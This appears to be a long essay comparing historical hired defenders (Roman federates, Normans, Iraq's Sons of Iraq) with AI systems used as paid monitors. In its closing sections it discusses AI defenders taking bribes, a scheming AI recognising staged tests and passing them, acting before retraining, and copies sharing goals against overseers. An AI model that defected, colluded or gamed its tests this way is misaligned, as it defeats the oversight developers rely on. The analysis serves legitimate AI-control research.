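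The emperor Zeno relied more heavily on rivalry. In the 470s two Gothic groups, each led by a man named Theoderic, were competing for Roman pay in the Balkans. Theoderic Strabo, "the Squinter", led Goths long settled in Thrace. Theoderic the Amal, who later took Italy from Odoacer, led the other group. According to Malchus, a Greek historian of the period, Zeno hired the Amal to attack Strabo in 478 and promised that two large Roman forces would join him on the march. Neither came, and the Amal's Roman guides led him through rough country to a steep hill where Strabo's men were waiting.

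Strabo rode up within earshot of the Amal's followers instead of attacking, and told them that the Romans wanted Goths to destroy one another and would be the only winners. He asked what had become of the horses and wealth they had set out with. He persuaded them, and they threatened to leave their leader unless he made peace. The two Theoderics agreed not to fight each other and sent separate demands to Zeno.

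Zeno divided the Goths again by winning Strabo over with a high command and pay for 13,000 men. But this was much more than he would have given if his army had appeared, and it left both Gothic forces intact. Strabo died in an accident in 481, and within a few years most of his people had joined the Amal. Zeno then faced one large Gothic army instead of two smaller ones, which helps to explain why he was glad to send it to Italy.

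### Rank and integration for commanders

A commander with a Roman career has more to lose by rebelling, and he may come to see himself as Roman. But rank could also feed ambition, as it did in Alaric and Gainas, who both resented having so little of it. The best example of success is Fravitta, who married a Roman woman of high family, lived in the Greek manner and reached the consulship. Stilicho, whose father was a Vandal, stayed loyal even when Honorius's soldiers came to kill him. His armed followers were ready to rescue him, but Zosimus, who had earlier accused him of greed and treachery, says that Stilicho forbade them with every kind of threat and offered his neck to the sword.

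Rome executed both men. Fravitta died in about 404, officially for letting Gainas escape, though he had probably lost a struggle at court. Integration had made both men loyal to the emperor but had not protected them from his other servants. An ambitious Goth who watched their careers could reasonably conclude that he would be safer commanding his own army than holding a consulship.

Ordinary soldiers received favours too. Theodosius stationed a picked corps of barbarians at Tomi, on the Black Sea. They had larger rations than any other troops, and the emperor gave them gold necklaces. According to Zosimus, they despised the Roman soldiers and planned to attack the town, so Gerontius, who commanded the garrison, led his men out and killed most of them. Theodosius was furious. He had Gerontius arrested and accused him of killing the men for the emperor's gifts. Gerontius escaped punishment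 only by spending nearly everything he owned on bribes.

Zosimus, who disliked Theodosius, treats Gerontius as a hero. But Gerontius admitted taking the necklaces, and only he could say what the dead men had been planning. If Theodosius was right, the favours had made the defenders' Roman colleagues envious rather than making the defenders disloyal. Either way, by arresting Gerontius, Theodosius showed his other hired troops that a Roman who killed them would at least have to answer for it, an assurance Honorius did not give in 408.

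### A Roman army strong enough to enforce terms

A state with a reliable army of its own can refuse a defender's demands and punish desertion. Stilicho had such an army when Radagaisus invaded Italy. Zosimus says Stilicho took about thirty cohorts from Ticinum (modern Pavia) and as many Alans and Huns as he could hire. The hired troops supplemented a Roman force they could not have replaced, so they had little to gain by changing sides.

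Two years later the army at Ticinum killed its own officers and the emperor's ministers. Zosimus thinks Honorius should then have either bought peace from Alaric for a small sum or gathered his legions on Alaric's route and put Sarus in command. Honorius did neither, and appointed generals whom the enemy despised. Alaric marched past Aquileia and Cremona and crossed the Po unopposed.

Local militias, as well as regular soldiers, could check a federate. In 399 a man named Valentine, from the small town of Selga in southern Asia Minor, gathered slaves and peasants who had fought bandits before. They trapped Tribigild's army at night on a narrow road between a cliff and a marsh and rolled boulders down on it, killing almost everyone. Tribigild escaped with 300 men by bribing the guards at the only exit, and he survived only because Gainas then sabotaged Leo's pursuit. The militia did more damage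 to the rebels than two Roman generals did, because its members were defending their own homes and did not answer to Gainas.

The other safeguards needed this kind of independent force to very different degrees. Ranked from the most dependent to the least, they are:

| Safeguard | What Rome needed its own forces to do |
|---|---|
| Dispersal | Defeat the group, or be clearly able to, before breaking it up |
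| Disarmament | Search everyone on entry and protect and control them afterwards |
| Control of food | Hold walls, passes and the sea, though not necessarily win a battle |
| Rival leaders | Give the chosen rival enough support that he did not need to join the others |
| Hostages and families | Guard them, and restrain any Roman who wanted to harm them |
| Rank and integration | Very little to grant it, but enough to refuse it to a rebel |

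The order of the middle rows is open to argument. Uldin killed Gainas without any Roman soldiers, but Zeno's plan collapsed because the Roman soldiers it relied on never came. Holding hostages took only a few guards, but they had to be very disciplined. Rank comes last because an emperor with no army could still confer it by letter, though by then the man who received it could usually demand it.

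## Land granted to Normans in return for defence

Rulers kept paying armed outsiders with land long after the western empire fell. The Normans took their name from the Northmen, Scandinavian raiders who settled around Rouen in northern France in the early tenth century. A Frankish king gave them land, which grew into a duchy that later fought his successors. In southern Italy, Normans who had come as hired soldiers came to rule most of the people who had hired them. In Anatolia, a Norman commander in Byzantine pay tried to found his own state but lost it within about three years.

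### Charles the Simple and Rollo

In 911 a Frankish army defeated a large Viking force at Chartres. Soon afterwards the West Frankish king, Charles III "the Simple", let a Viking leader named Rollo and his companions hold Rouen and the land between it and the sea. Earlier kings had paid Vikings to go away. Lößlein (2019), in *Royal Power in the Late Carolingian Age*, counts five such treaties in the decades before, each made when a king's army could do no more. These treaties brought only short relief. When King Carloman II died, the Vikings he had paid came straight back, claiming that his death had ended the agreement.

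Charles made his treaty after a victory, and he wanted the Vikings to stay. Rouen controls the lower Seine, the river route to Paris, and a Viking group settled there could block it to others. Helmerichs, in *Rollo*, thinks that these Northmen already held the city, so the king was formally recognizing what they had taken. The emperor Charles the Fat had made a similar grant in 882, when he gave Frisia to a Viking named Gottfrid. Gottfrid accepted baptism and married into the royal family, but the Franks killed him three years later.

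No text of the treaty with Rollo survives. The earliest evidence, according to *Early Normandy* (2023), is a charter of March 918 in which Charles gave an abbey's lands to the monks of Saint-Germain-des-Prés. He left out the part he had already granted to the Northmen of the Seine, "namely to Rollo and his companions", for the protection of the kingdom (*pro tutela regni*).

Those three Latin words could mean that Charles hired Rollo to keep other Vikings out, or that he gave up the land to protect the kingdom from Rollo himself, which would make it tribute. Lößlein accepts that the phrase is ambiguous but finds the first meaning plausible, given where the land lay. Davy (2020), in *Pro tutela regni*, goes further and argues that the king deliberately planned a march, a frontier district with a military purpose. Searle (1985), in *Frankish Rivalries and Norse Warriors*, instead connects the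 grants with the internal politics of northern Francia, where king and magnates competed for power. The charter is too short to settle the matter, but it gives Rollo no title, which is slight evidence against the idea that Charles had made him a royal officer.

### What Dudo adds

The familiar story comes from Dudo of Saint-Quentin, a Frankish cleric who wrote roughly a century later. In his account, Charles met Rollo at Saint-Clair-sur-Epte and gave him the land from the river Epte to the sea as permanent property, Brittany to live off while the ruined fields recovered, and his daughter Gisela in marriage. Rollo refused to kiss the king's foot and told one of his warriors to do it. The man lifted the foot to his mouth without bending, and the king fell on his back.

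Rollo's grandson, Duke Richard I, commissioned the work, and Dudo's chief informant was the duke's half-brother, Ralph of Ivry. Dudo's patrons therefore had an interest in presenting the founder as someone who bargained with a king as an equal and owned his land outright. Dudo also credits Rollo with raids that Frankish annalists attribute to other Viking leaders in the 870s and 880s, and he presents the defeat at Chartres as a tactical withdrawal. The marriage looks borrowed too, since Gottfrid's bride was also called Gisela, although Charles did have a daughter of that name. Helmerichs finds no verifiable facts about Rollo in the account.

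Little contemporary evidence survives besides the charter and the work of Flodoard, a priest of Reims. He says that after the battle of Chartres the Northmen received Rouen and some coastal districts and agreed to become Christians. He mentions Rollo by name only twice.

### Whether the Northmen kept other raiders out

Lößlein thinks that the bargain held for about a decade, and that the Northmen broke it in 923 only because Charles urged them to. This is probably right, but the evidence for the peaceful years is mostly a lack of recorded raids. No major Frankish annalist was at work between 900 and 919, so a raid up the Seine could have gone unrecorded. Some raiders may also have avoided the Seine because they found easier plunder further west. Vikings overran Brittany in these years, and in 921 Robert of Neustria, the most powerful of Charles's nobles, granted Brittany and Nantes to a Viking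 group on the Loire in return for conversion. Rollo's people also kept their ties with the raiders. According to Mondes normands' *The making of the Duchy of Normandy*, Viking bands continued to use the Norman coast and sold what they stole in Rouen.

The peace ended when the Franks began to fight one another. In 922 Charles's nobles drove him out and made Robert king. Robert died in battle the next year, but his side won. Charles repeatedly asked Ragenold, the leader of the Loire Vikings, for help. Many Northmen from Rouen, to whom Charles had promised more land, joined Ragenold in plundering Frankish territory.

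Charles had hired the Northmen to protect the kingdom, and now he paid them to attack it. Whether they were disloyal depends on whether they worked for Charles or for the realm. Rollo seems to have thought they worked for Charles. In 928, after Count Herbert of Vermandois had abandoned the captive king, Rollo kept Herbert's son hostage until Herbert committed himself to Charles again.

Charles's successor, Ralph, could not expel the Northmen, and in 924 the Franks made peace by raising a special tax to pay them and granting them Maine and the Bessin, the country around Bayeux. The next year the Northmen of Rouen broke the agreement and raided as far as Amiens and Noyon. The Franks retaliated by ravaging the land around Rouen and destroying the fortress of Eu, although Rollo had sent a thousand men to help hold it. Flodoard does not name Rollo among the raiders of 923 to 925, and Lößlein suspects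 that he was still only one of several chiefs, in which case a treaty with him could not bind the others.

In 933 Ralph granted Rollo's son, William Longsword, another stretch of coast, probably the Cotentin and Avranchin in the west. Helmerichs doubts that either king controlled the land he granted. He thinks Ralph was letting Northmen who recognised him take what they could from Northmen who did not. The king gave up almost nothing by making such grants, but each one gave the rulers of Rouen a claim to a larger territory.

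### From grant to duchy

Historians disagree about how fast the settlers became Frankish. According to Helmerichs's *The Rollonid Principality*, David Bates thinks it took about a generation, while Searle thinks the settlers kept their own ways well into the eleventh century. Conversion was uneven. Before 928 an archbishop of Rouen asked for advice about Northmen who had accepted baptism, some twice, and still killed priests and sacrificed to idols. Yet Rollo's children married into Frankish noble families, and the rulers of Rouen kept the old Frankish districts and modelled their coins on Frankish ones.

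Becoming Frankish had its own dangers. Dudo tells of a chief named Riulf who rebelled against William because he thought him too close to the Franks. William offered to give way, but his men shamed him into fighting. Helmerichs, in *William Longsword*, is inclined to believe the outline of the story, because Dudo was unlikely to invent one that made one of his heroes look like a coward. William survived, joined in Frankish politics and made peace with the new king, Louis IV. In 942 the count of Flanders invited him to a meeting and had him killed.

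Louis then tried to take Rouen for himself while William's son Richard was a child. He fought newly arrived pagan Vikings and some Northmen who had given up Christianity, and in 945 Northmen captured him. McNair (2015), in *The politics of being Norman in the reign of Richard the Fearless*, argues that Richard learned from these years that behaving like a Frankish count, as his father had, did not protect the family. In the 960s, about fifty years after the grant to his grandfather Rollo, Richard brought pagan warbands fresh from the north into the kingdom to help him fight Count Theobald of Blois. They killed Theobald's son and burned Chartres.

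Richard also began to present himself as ruler of the Normans, a people distinct from the Franks. McNair thinks Richard did this partly to win over the newcomers, who cared little for Frankish titles. In a charter of 968 he set "Franks" and "Normans" side by side throughout, though he acknowledged Hugh Capet, the future king, as his lord.

The later dukes sometimes helped the French kings. Duke Robert helped Henry I recover his throne in the 1030s, and Henry helped Robert's son William defeat a revolt in 1047. But Henry then turned against William and invaded Normandy in 1054 and 1057, losing both times. In 1066 William conquered England, which gave the king of France a vassal who was also a king. The French crown did not get Normandy back until 1204.

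### Southern Italy and the price of a Norman

The Normans who went to Italy in the early eleventh century found several governments that might hire them. The Byzantine empire ruled Apulia and Calabria, Lombard princes ruled Salerno, Capua and Benevento, and Naples, Amalfi and Gaeta were small separate states. Nearly all of these powers were at odds with a neighbour.

Around 1027 Prince Pandulf IV of Capua drove Duke Sergius IV out of Naples. Sergius recovered the city with the help of Normans under Rainulf Drengot, and in about 1030 he gave Rainulf his sister in marriage and the town of Aversa, which lay between Naples and Capua. The land was a reward for service and a barrier against the next attack. It was the first territory any Norman held in Italy. A few years later Rainulf's wife died, Pandulf offered him a niece in marriage, and Rainulf changed sides but kept Aversa. Amatus, a monk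 of Montecassino, says that Sergius entered a monastery in his grief. When Prince Guaimar of Salerno became the stronger patron, Rainulf left Pandulf too. In 1038, at Guaimar's request, the German emperor Conrad II recognised Rainulf as count of Aversa.

A rival employer raises the price of soldiers even if they fight no better. Suppose Sergius has a 50% chance of holding Naples if the Normans stay out, 70% if they fight for him and 30% if they fight for Pandulf of Capua. Hiring them improves his chances by 20 percentage points if they would otherwise go home, but by 40 if they would otherwise join Pandulf, so in the second case he should be willing to pay about twice as much. Pandulf can reason in the same way, and the winner may pay far more than the Normans' help would be worth if no rival could hire them.

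The bidding also helps to explain why the princes paid in land. A band of horsemen needed an income every year, which land could provide and gold could not once it ran out. But land was harder to withdraw than wages, as Rome had found in Aquitaine. Aversa gave newcomers from Normandy somewhere to go, and Rainulf's following grew.

William of Apulia, who told the Normans' story in verse in the 1090s, says that they never wanted any Lombard prince to win outright, and helped first one and then another so that none was ruined. William wrote for Guiscard's son, Geoffrey Malaterra wrote for Guiscard's brother Roger, and Amatus wrote in praise of Guiscard and the Norman prince of Capua. All three had reason to make the Normans look brave and their employers mean or faithless, but less reason to invent a calculation that does the Normans little credit.

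### Apulia, Civitate and the pope's investiture

Guaimar lent about 300 Normans to a Byzantine expedition against Muslim Sicily in 1038. Malaterra claims Guaimar was glad to see them go, because people had warned him that they would take his land. The Normans fought well and then quarrelled with the Byzantine commanders over plunder. Arduin, a Lombard who spoke for the Normans, was flogged. The Byzantines nevertheless put him in charge of the Apulian town of Melfi soon afterwards. He went to Aversa, offered the Normans half of whatever they could conquer, and let them into Melfi in 1041.

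With most of the empire's troops still tied up in Sicily, the Normans and their Lombard allies won three battles that year. At first the Normans fought under non-Norman leaders, one of whom, Argyrus, went over to the Byzantines for money and a title. The Normans then chose their own chief, William Iron Arm, and divided Apulia into twelve lordships, some of which the Byzantines still held. Guaimar, who had not ordered the conquest and could not have prevented it, recognised it by becoming their overlord, and gave William his niece in marriage. Graham Loud, in *The Age of Robert Guiscard* (2000), treats the Norman takeover as slow, piecemeal and initially unplanned. For many years each prince could reasonably believe that the Normans were mainly a problem for his enemies.

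The Normans' employers and victims united against them only in the early 1050s. Pope Leo IX had heard many complaints of Norman plundering and had taken Benevento under his protection. He gathered Italian troops and several hundred Swabian foot soldiers from Germany, and arranged to join forces with Argyrus, who was now a Byzantine commander. Guaimar refused to take part, and conspirators murdered him in 1052.

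The Normans caught Pope Leo's army near Civitate in June 1053, before Argyrus could reach it. They were outnumbered and so short of food that they were eating unripe grain. They offered to hold their lands from the pope and serve him, but his side demanded that they leave Italy. Most of Leo's Italian troops fled the battle, and his Swabians fought until the Normans had killed nearly all of them. The Normans then knelt to Leo, asked his forgiveness and kept him at Benevento for about nine months. He died soon after his release.

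Six years later another pope, Nicholas II, made the bargain that Leo had refused. Norman troops had helped Nicholas against a rival pope backed by Roman nobles. At Melfi in August 1059, Nicholas invested Robert Guiscard, William Iron Arm's half-brother, as duke of Apulia and Calabria and future duke of Sicily. Guiscard swore to defend the papacy, to support the proper election of popes, and to pay twelve pence a year for each yoke of oxen on his land.

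Nicholas did not hold any of the land he granted. The Normans already held much of Apulia and Calabria, and Muslims held Sicily. Guiscard gained a title that no Lombard prince or Byzantine governor would have given him, and the promise of Sicily turned his family's ambitions away from Rome. He was a useful but unreliable vassal. He took Bari, the last Byzantine city in Italy, in 1071, and Salerno from his brother-in-law five years later. Pope Gregory VII excommunicated him in 1074, then made peace in 1080 because he needed soldiers against the German king, Henry IV. In 1084, when Henry's men held Rome and Gregory was trapped in a fortress, Guiscard came as he had sworn to do. He rescued the pope, but his troops burned and looted so much of the city that Gregory had to leave with them.

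### Roussel de Bailleul in Anatolia

The Byzantine empire also hired Normans for its eastern frontier, and two of their commanders had rebelled before Roussel did. Hervé Frangopoulos left in the 1050s when the emperor refused him a higher rank. Robert Crispin revolted in 1069 over what he considered poor rewards. The government later forgave Crispin and used him again, which may have led his successor to think that revolt carried little risk.

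The successor was Roussel de Bailleul, who had fought in Sicily under Guiscard's brother. In 1071 the Seljuk Turks defeated and captured the emperor Romanos IV at Manzikert, and the empire fell into civil war. Two years later the new emperor, Michael VII, sent an army under Isaac Komnenos that included Roussel and 400 Frankish horsemen to fight the Turks. Isaac and Roussel quarrelled on the march, Roussel left with his men, and the Turks defeated and captured Isaac. Roussel then occupied towns in north-eastern Anatolia, collected their taxes, and defended them against Turkish raiders.

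Michael sent his uncle, the Caesar John Doukas, with a larger army. The other Frankish mercenaries in it changed sides at the Zompos bridge on the Sangarios river, and Roussel captured John. Roussel then advanced to the shore opposite Constantinople and proclaimed his prisoner emperor. This was shrewd, since Greeks who would not follow a Norman might follow a Doukas. It also alarmed Michael far more than the loss of a distant province.

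Michael could not beat Roussel with his own troops, so he hired Turks under a chief named Artuk. They defeated and captured Roussel, but his wife ransomed him before the emperor could, and he went back to his towns. Michael next sent a young general, Alexios Komnenos, with few men and almost no money. Alexios promised another Turkish chief a large payment, and the Turk seized Roussel at a feast. Alexios then had to raise the money in the city of Amaseia. Roussel had been protecting the citizens when the government had not, and the historian Nikephoros Bryennios, Alexios's son-in-law, says that they rioted in Roussel's favour. He says that Alexios then pretended to have Roussel blinded so that they would give up hope of his return.

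Michael Attaleiates, a judge who had travelled with the army, blamed Michael VII's ministers for the affair. He dedicated his history to the general who later overthrew Michael, so he had reason to exaggerate their failings. But the outcome supports part of his criticism. The emperor had removed a few thousand Normans by inviting Turkish forces deep into Anatolia. Later claimants to the throne hired Turks as well, and by 1081 Turks held Nicaea, less than a hundred miles from the capital. Michael released Roussel in 1077 because he needed his help against another rebel. Roussel died soon afterwards.

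### Why the three cases ended differently

| | Normandy | Southern Italy | Anatolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's strength at the start | Had just won a major battle | No prince could dominate the others | Had just lost one, but still had money and titles to offer |
| Rival employers | Few in 911, several after 922 | Many throughout | One government, with rival claimants to the throne |
| When the Normans got land | Mostly before the service, though they may already have held it | Aversa after service; most of Apulia by conquest, with recognition later | Roussel seized it after leaving his post |
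| Local religion and law | Adopted over several generations | Already Catholic; largely left local law in place | Christian but not Greek; kept existing taxes |

Charles could make a defensible bargain in Normandy in 911 because Rollo had recently seen the strength of a Frankish army. That strength restrained the Northmen only while the king and his nobles acted together, and after 922 they were fighting each other. The same Northmen then obtained two more grants in eleven years.

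The number of employers explains more of the difference between Italy and Anatolia. When Rainulf left Naples, Capua offered him a bride, and Salerno and the German emperor were later willing to confirm his holdings. Roussel had no such patron. He tried to create one by proclaiming John Doukas emperor, which nearly worked for a short time. Otherwise he could only hold out alone against a government that could hire other soldiers. But this competition among soldiers harmed the empire, because the Turks who underbid the Normans were far more numerous.

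Granting land only after the service was done gave employers limited protection. Sergius waited until Rainulf had won back Naples before giving him Aversa, but after that he had nothing left to withhold. The papal grant of Sicily was closer to a deferred reward, since the Normans could benefit from it only after years of fighting Muslims. But they would take the island with their own army, and the pope could not have stopped them.

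A shared religion did not make the Normans loyal either. Those who captured Pope Leo IX belonged to his own church. But religion did affect what an employer could offer, because a title from the pope was worth having only to people who recognised his authority. In Normandy, baptism and marriage drew Rollo's family into Frankish politics, where they could help or harm the king more than a band of pagans on the coast could.

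Byzantium had better results with men who came alone. Around 1081, as Guiscard prepared to invade the empire, a Norman noble named Roger, son of Dagobert, deserted to Alexios Komnenos, who was now emperor, and told him about the preparations. Roger stayed in Byzantine service and founded a noble family there. He had brought no army, and he could not safely go back to Guiscard.

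## Why hired defenders turned, and how far AI resembles them

Roger, son of Dagobert, had no followers to rebel with. The commanders who became serious threats to their employers all had armed followers who obeyed them over the employer. But Wallia and Rollo had such followers too, and they seem to have kept their bargains for years. Having their own troops made it possible for defenders to defect, but something else determined whether and when they did.

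### Testing the causes

Five other causes are plausible. The employer may have broken its terms or grown weak. A rival may have bid for the defenders, or they may already have held land or a post that the employer needed. The employer's own subsidies may also have made their leader powerful. The table checks all of these except the subsidies against nine defections. It omits the Saxons in Britain, whose quarrel is known only from Gildas.

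| Defection | Had the employer broken its terms? | Was the employer weak or divided? | Was there a rival employer or patron? | Did the defenders already hold land or a vital post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goths on the Danube, 376 | Yes, over food | Yes, locally | No | No |
| Alaric, 395 | Not clearly | Yes, two rival courts | No | Yes, in the usual view of the 382 treaty |
| Barbarian troops in Italy, 408 | Yes, Romans killed their families | Yes | Yes, Alaric | No |
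| Honoriaci in Spain, 409 | No known breach | Yes, civil war | Yes, the invaders | Yes, the mountain passes |
| Euric, after 466 | No single breach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Odoacer's troops, 476 | No known breach | Yes | Yes, Odoacer | No |
| Northmen of Rouen, 925 | No known breach | Yes, recent civil war | Not clearly | Yes |
| Rainulf, 1030s | No known breach | Yes | Yes, Capua | Yes |
| Roussel, 1073 | No known breach | Yes, civil war | No | No, he seized towns afterwards |

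Two of the most destructive revolts happened because employers broke their agreements with the defenders. These are the only clear cases of employers doing so, but there may have been others, since nearly all the writers were on the employers' side. Most of the other defenders who turned wanted more than they had agreed to.

An employer's overall strength seems to have mattered less than whether it could still refuse the defenders something they wanted. Weakness or division appears in every row, but the western empire was also weak in 416, when Wallia came to terms, and weaker still in 451, when the Visigoths fought Attila. In 416 Rome could still withhold grain from Wallia's hungry people, and in 451 the Visigoths had the same enemy as Rome.

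Land was a risky form of pay. Euric would keep Aquitaine whether or not he obeyed the emperor, so the grant no longer gave him a reason to serve. A rival employer could also replace what the first one withheld, as Capua did for Rainulf, but Euric and Roussel hoped to do without an employer.

According to the argument about subsidies, Rome created many of its own enemies. Along the northern frontier it picked local leaders to negotiate with, favoured them with trade and gifts, and used them as allies in war, which turned petty chiefs into kings. Arminius, who destroyed three legions in the Teutoburg Forest in AD 9, had served Rome as an officer. The pattern recurred when Alaric's Roman command gave him access to arsenals and when the emperor Zeno paid Theoderic Strabo for 13,000 men. The argument does not explain the Gothic revolt of 376, because the Huns had driven those Goths to the Danube.

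Subsidies of this kind can raise the price of loyalty. In the earlier example of linear preferences, a defender that could lower its employer's chance of keeping control by 5 percentage points cost about 6% of a takeover's value. If it spent its pay on increasing that effect to 10 points, its loyalty would cost about 12% the next time they bargained.

### Machiavelli's argument

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who had organised a militia for his city, made the classic case against mercenaries in chapter 12 of *The Prince*, written in 1513. He argues that they fight only for a small wage, which is not enough to make anyone willing to die. He also considers any mercenary captain dangerous, because he will lose the war if he is incompetent and pursue his own greatness if he is capable. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then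 allied with them against Milan and made himself its duke.

In chapter 13 of The Prince, Machiavelli argues that auxiliaries, troops sent by another ruler whom they still obey, are worse than mercenaries. The ruler who invited them is ruined if they lose and becomes their prisoner if they win. Auxiliaries arrive already united, while mercenaries need time after a victory before they can harm their employer, because he assembled them and chose their commander. Rome's federates resembled both, since Rome paid them like mercenaries but they came with their own leaders.

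Machiavelli traces Rome's decline to the hiring of the Goths and says Rome's strength then passed to them, but the dates do not fit well. Rome had relied on foreign troops for centuries, including while it was expanding, and its own legions had been making and killing emperors long before 376. Roman soldiers also carried out the massacre of 408 that led many hired troops to join Alaric.

The main objection to Machiavelli's argument is that he compares hired soldiers with a loyal native army, which the employer may not have. Theodosius had no better army in reserve when he made peace with the Goths in 382. Machiavelli's own militia fled from Spanish troops at Prato in 1512. He also explains away mercenaries' successes, and his reasoning would let no record of good service count in their favour. Florence had gained territory with hired captains, but he credits luck, and says nobody could know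 whether one of them, John Hawkwood, was loyal, because he never won.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of a native army would be an AI it knew to be aligned. A developer that had one would hardly need a paid defender. Machiavelli's advice is therefore a good reason to keep working on alignment, but it is little help to a company that must choose a monitor before that work succeeds.

### What the cases can prove

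Selective recording alone could make hired defenders look far more dangerous than they were. Chroniclers wrote about the sack of Rome but had little reason to mention a garrison that did its job for thirty years. Suppose rulers made 200 such bargains and 20 of them, or 10%, ended in betrayal. If writers recorded 90% of the betrayals and 10% of the successes, the surviving record would contain 18 of each, and a historian who counted them would conclude that half of all defenders turned.

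The Roman record shows signs of such a gap. Most of the settlements of laeti and similar groups listed in the register from about AD 400 appear in no story. On the northern frontier in the early fourth century, peaceful years far outnumbered years of open war, but the histories are mostly about the wars.

Employers also tended to hire outsiders when they were already in trouble. A government that is about to collapse may collapse whoever it hires, so the fall of Orestes in 476 is poor evidence that hiring outsiders caused it. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing what would have happened without the defenders. Without them, Rome might have lost Gaul to Attila in 451, or lost Aquitaine to the Goths decades earlier than it did.

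The cases are also not independent. The events of 376, 395 and 408 involved overlapping groups of people, and each revolt affected what the next group expected from Rome. The nine cases therefore provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

The Roman cases show that hired defenders can turn on an employer who has kept the agreement, that a settlement can last for decades and still end in the loss of a province, and that an employer may be able to enforce a bargain in one reign but not in the next. They don't provide a rate of defection that anyone could apply to AI.

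### The Sons of Iraq

A modern case has much better records. In late 2006, Sunni tribes and insurgents who had fought alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq, or tolerated it, began to change sides. From June 2007 the US military paid many of them to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods, and eventually called them the Sons of Iraq. It spent about $370 million on the programme, which at its peak had roughly 100,000 members under 779 agreements.

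*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) examined whether these defenders helped to reduce the violence, using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. In each of 38 areas, it compared the trend in violence in the three months before the Sons of Iraq started work with the trend in the three months after. Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the areas. The average decline rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points a month, measured against each area's worst month. Longer and shorter periods gave similar results.

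But the "surge" of 30,000 extra American troops was arriving at about the same time, with orders to live among Iraqis and protect them. Biddle and his co-authors conclude that neither the troops nor the new allies would have been enough alone. The former insurgents knew where their old comrades lived and hid their bombs, and the Americans could protect people who shared that information. Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times before the surge. All four attempts failed, at least three of them mainly because the groups could not survive al-Qaeda's counterattacks.

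The timing supports this account without proving it. Biddle and colleagues had little direct evidence of what the Sunnis were thinking, and critics replied that they had overestimated the Sons of Iraq's part in the decline in violence. *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), accepts that commanders believed the programme had worked, but finds that nobody had kept the records needed to separate its effect from that of the surge.

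According to the same audit, the Americans handed the programme over to the Iraqi government, which many members distrusted, between October 2008 and April 2009. The government promised jobs to 95,120 members but by January 2011 had offered only 39,224 (about 41%), and none since November 2009. It paid wages on time in only 42% of cases. American officials reported growing distrust and a fear that insurgents were gaining influence over the men.

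They did not report a general revolt. Civilian deaths averaged about 200 a month from June 2008 to June 2011, roughly a tenth of the rate in late 2006. Two years of late pay and broken promises did not quickly reverse the drop in deaths, although American troops were still in the country. The figures end before those troops left in December 2011 and before Islamic State seized much of northern and western Iraq in 2014, so they do not show whether the broken promises did damage later.

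The programme limited what a defector could do. Members had to pass local vetting and enter their details in a biometric database. They could work only in their own sectors and only defensively, and coalition forces were not allowed to give them weapons, though many had their own. Payment was controlled less carefully. SIGIR found that officers often gave the money to a group's leader without checking who had worked, a practice that strengthens the leader. In one group that officers paid individually, only 454 of the 545 registered members collected their wages.

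The Sons of Iraq were valuable largely because of what they knew about their former allies, as an AI informer would be, and they needed protection from those allies once they had shared it. Responsibility for keeping the promise then fell to people who hadn't made it, which could also happen if an AI company changed its management, went bankrupt or came under government control.

### Where AI differs

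A developer can monitor an AI in ways that no emperor could monitor a Gothic king. Theodosius learned of the split among his Gothic leaders only by chance, at a banquet. A developer can read an AI's messages and the code it writes, and perhaps in time its internal reasoning. This access helps the developer only as far as it understands what it reads.

Developers can test an AI defender by copying it. They can put 1,000 copies in a staged situation and count how many take a bribe, whereas Rome could find out only once whether Alaric would rebel in 395. If none do, the chance that such a copy would take a bribe is probably below about 0.3%. That figure assumes the AI can't tell a staged bribe from a real one, because a scheming AI that recognised the tests would pass them all.

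The developer can also retrain an AI defender in days, while Rome needed a generation or more to turn outsiders into Romans. If retraining works, the developer doesn't need a bargain. But an AI that expects to be retrained has a reason to act first, and a promise to the AI means less if the developer can change what it wants.

The developer's greatest advantage over Rome is that it can switch the defender off. Honorius could not do that to Alaric's army, and a Roman who wanted to end a federate's service by force had to fight a war. The power is useful only if the developer notices the defection in time and can manage without the defender. It may also weaken the AI's incentive to be loyal. Like the barbarian soldiers in Italy after the massacre of 408, an AI whose developer will retire it whatever it does has little to lose by defecting, unless its pay will still be honored after it is retired.

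Other differences favour the hired defender. An AI can multiply as fast as it can get computers, while Alaric gathered his largest army only after several years and a massacre by Romans that drove men to join him. The Goths were also divided, with Sarus and Fravitta fighting for Rome while others rebelled. Copies of one model may divide too, as they did in Google DeepMind's swarm, but they share any flaw in the model's goals.

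AI systems can act too fast for their employer to change its mind. Honorius had nearly two years to accept one of Alaric's offers, whereas the cheats in the swarm used up every remaining problem in less than half an hour. Fast defenders can also stop fast attackers, but people would have to settle the defenders' terms in advance because they could not renegotiate during an attack.

An AI defender may be much like the systems it watches. Goths fought other Goths for pay despite their shared origins, which is mildly encouraging. But Goths had separate careers and families, and one leader's success could ruin another. Two AIs with the same training might want the same outcome and not care which of them brought it about, so we can learn little from the Roman cases about defenders that similar to their opponents.

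Finally, a stronger model may replace the defender within months. A short career leaves less time to build a following or learn every weakness in the employer's defences, but it also leaves less future pay to lose, so the final weeks may be the most tempting time to defect. The more serious problem for the employer is that each new defender is more capable than the last. Rome grew weaker over generations as it lost land, taxes and soldiers, but a developer could fall behind its defenders without any such loss, because they improve faster than its ability to check them.

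### How writers on AI have used such precedents

A catalogue of historical precedents for AI catastrophe, published in 2026, devotes one of its thirteen sections to hired forces that turn on their employers. That section's ten examples include Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Saxons in Britain, Carthage's unpaid mercenaries and the Wagner Group, which marched on Moscow in 2023. The author infers that people may hire powerful AI systems as if they were loyal contractors and give them control of vital systems without fully aligning the AIs' interests with their own. An employer that then lost control would be worse off than if it had hired nobody, because the defender would already be inside its defences.

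The warning is reasonable about what could happen, but the list is weak evidence of how likely it is, because all ten cases went badly for the employer and the list includes no hired force that served well for comparison. Some cases also fit the heading poorly. Microsoft overtook IBM by using rights IBM had left it in their contract, and some of Napoleon's Polish soldiers changed sides in Haiti because they objected to re-enslaving people. Carthage had delayed and cut its soldiers' wages, and the Catalan Company devastated Byzantine Thrace after the court arranged the murder of its commander. These last two cases count at least as much against mistreating a defender as against hiring one.

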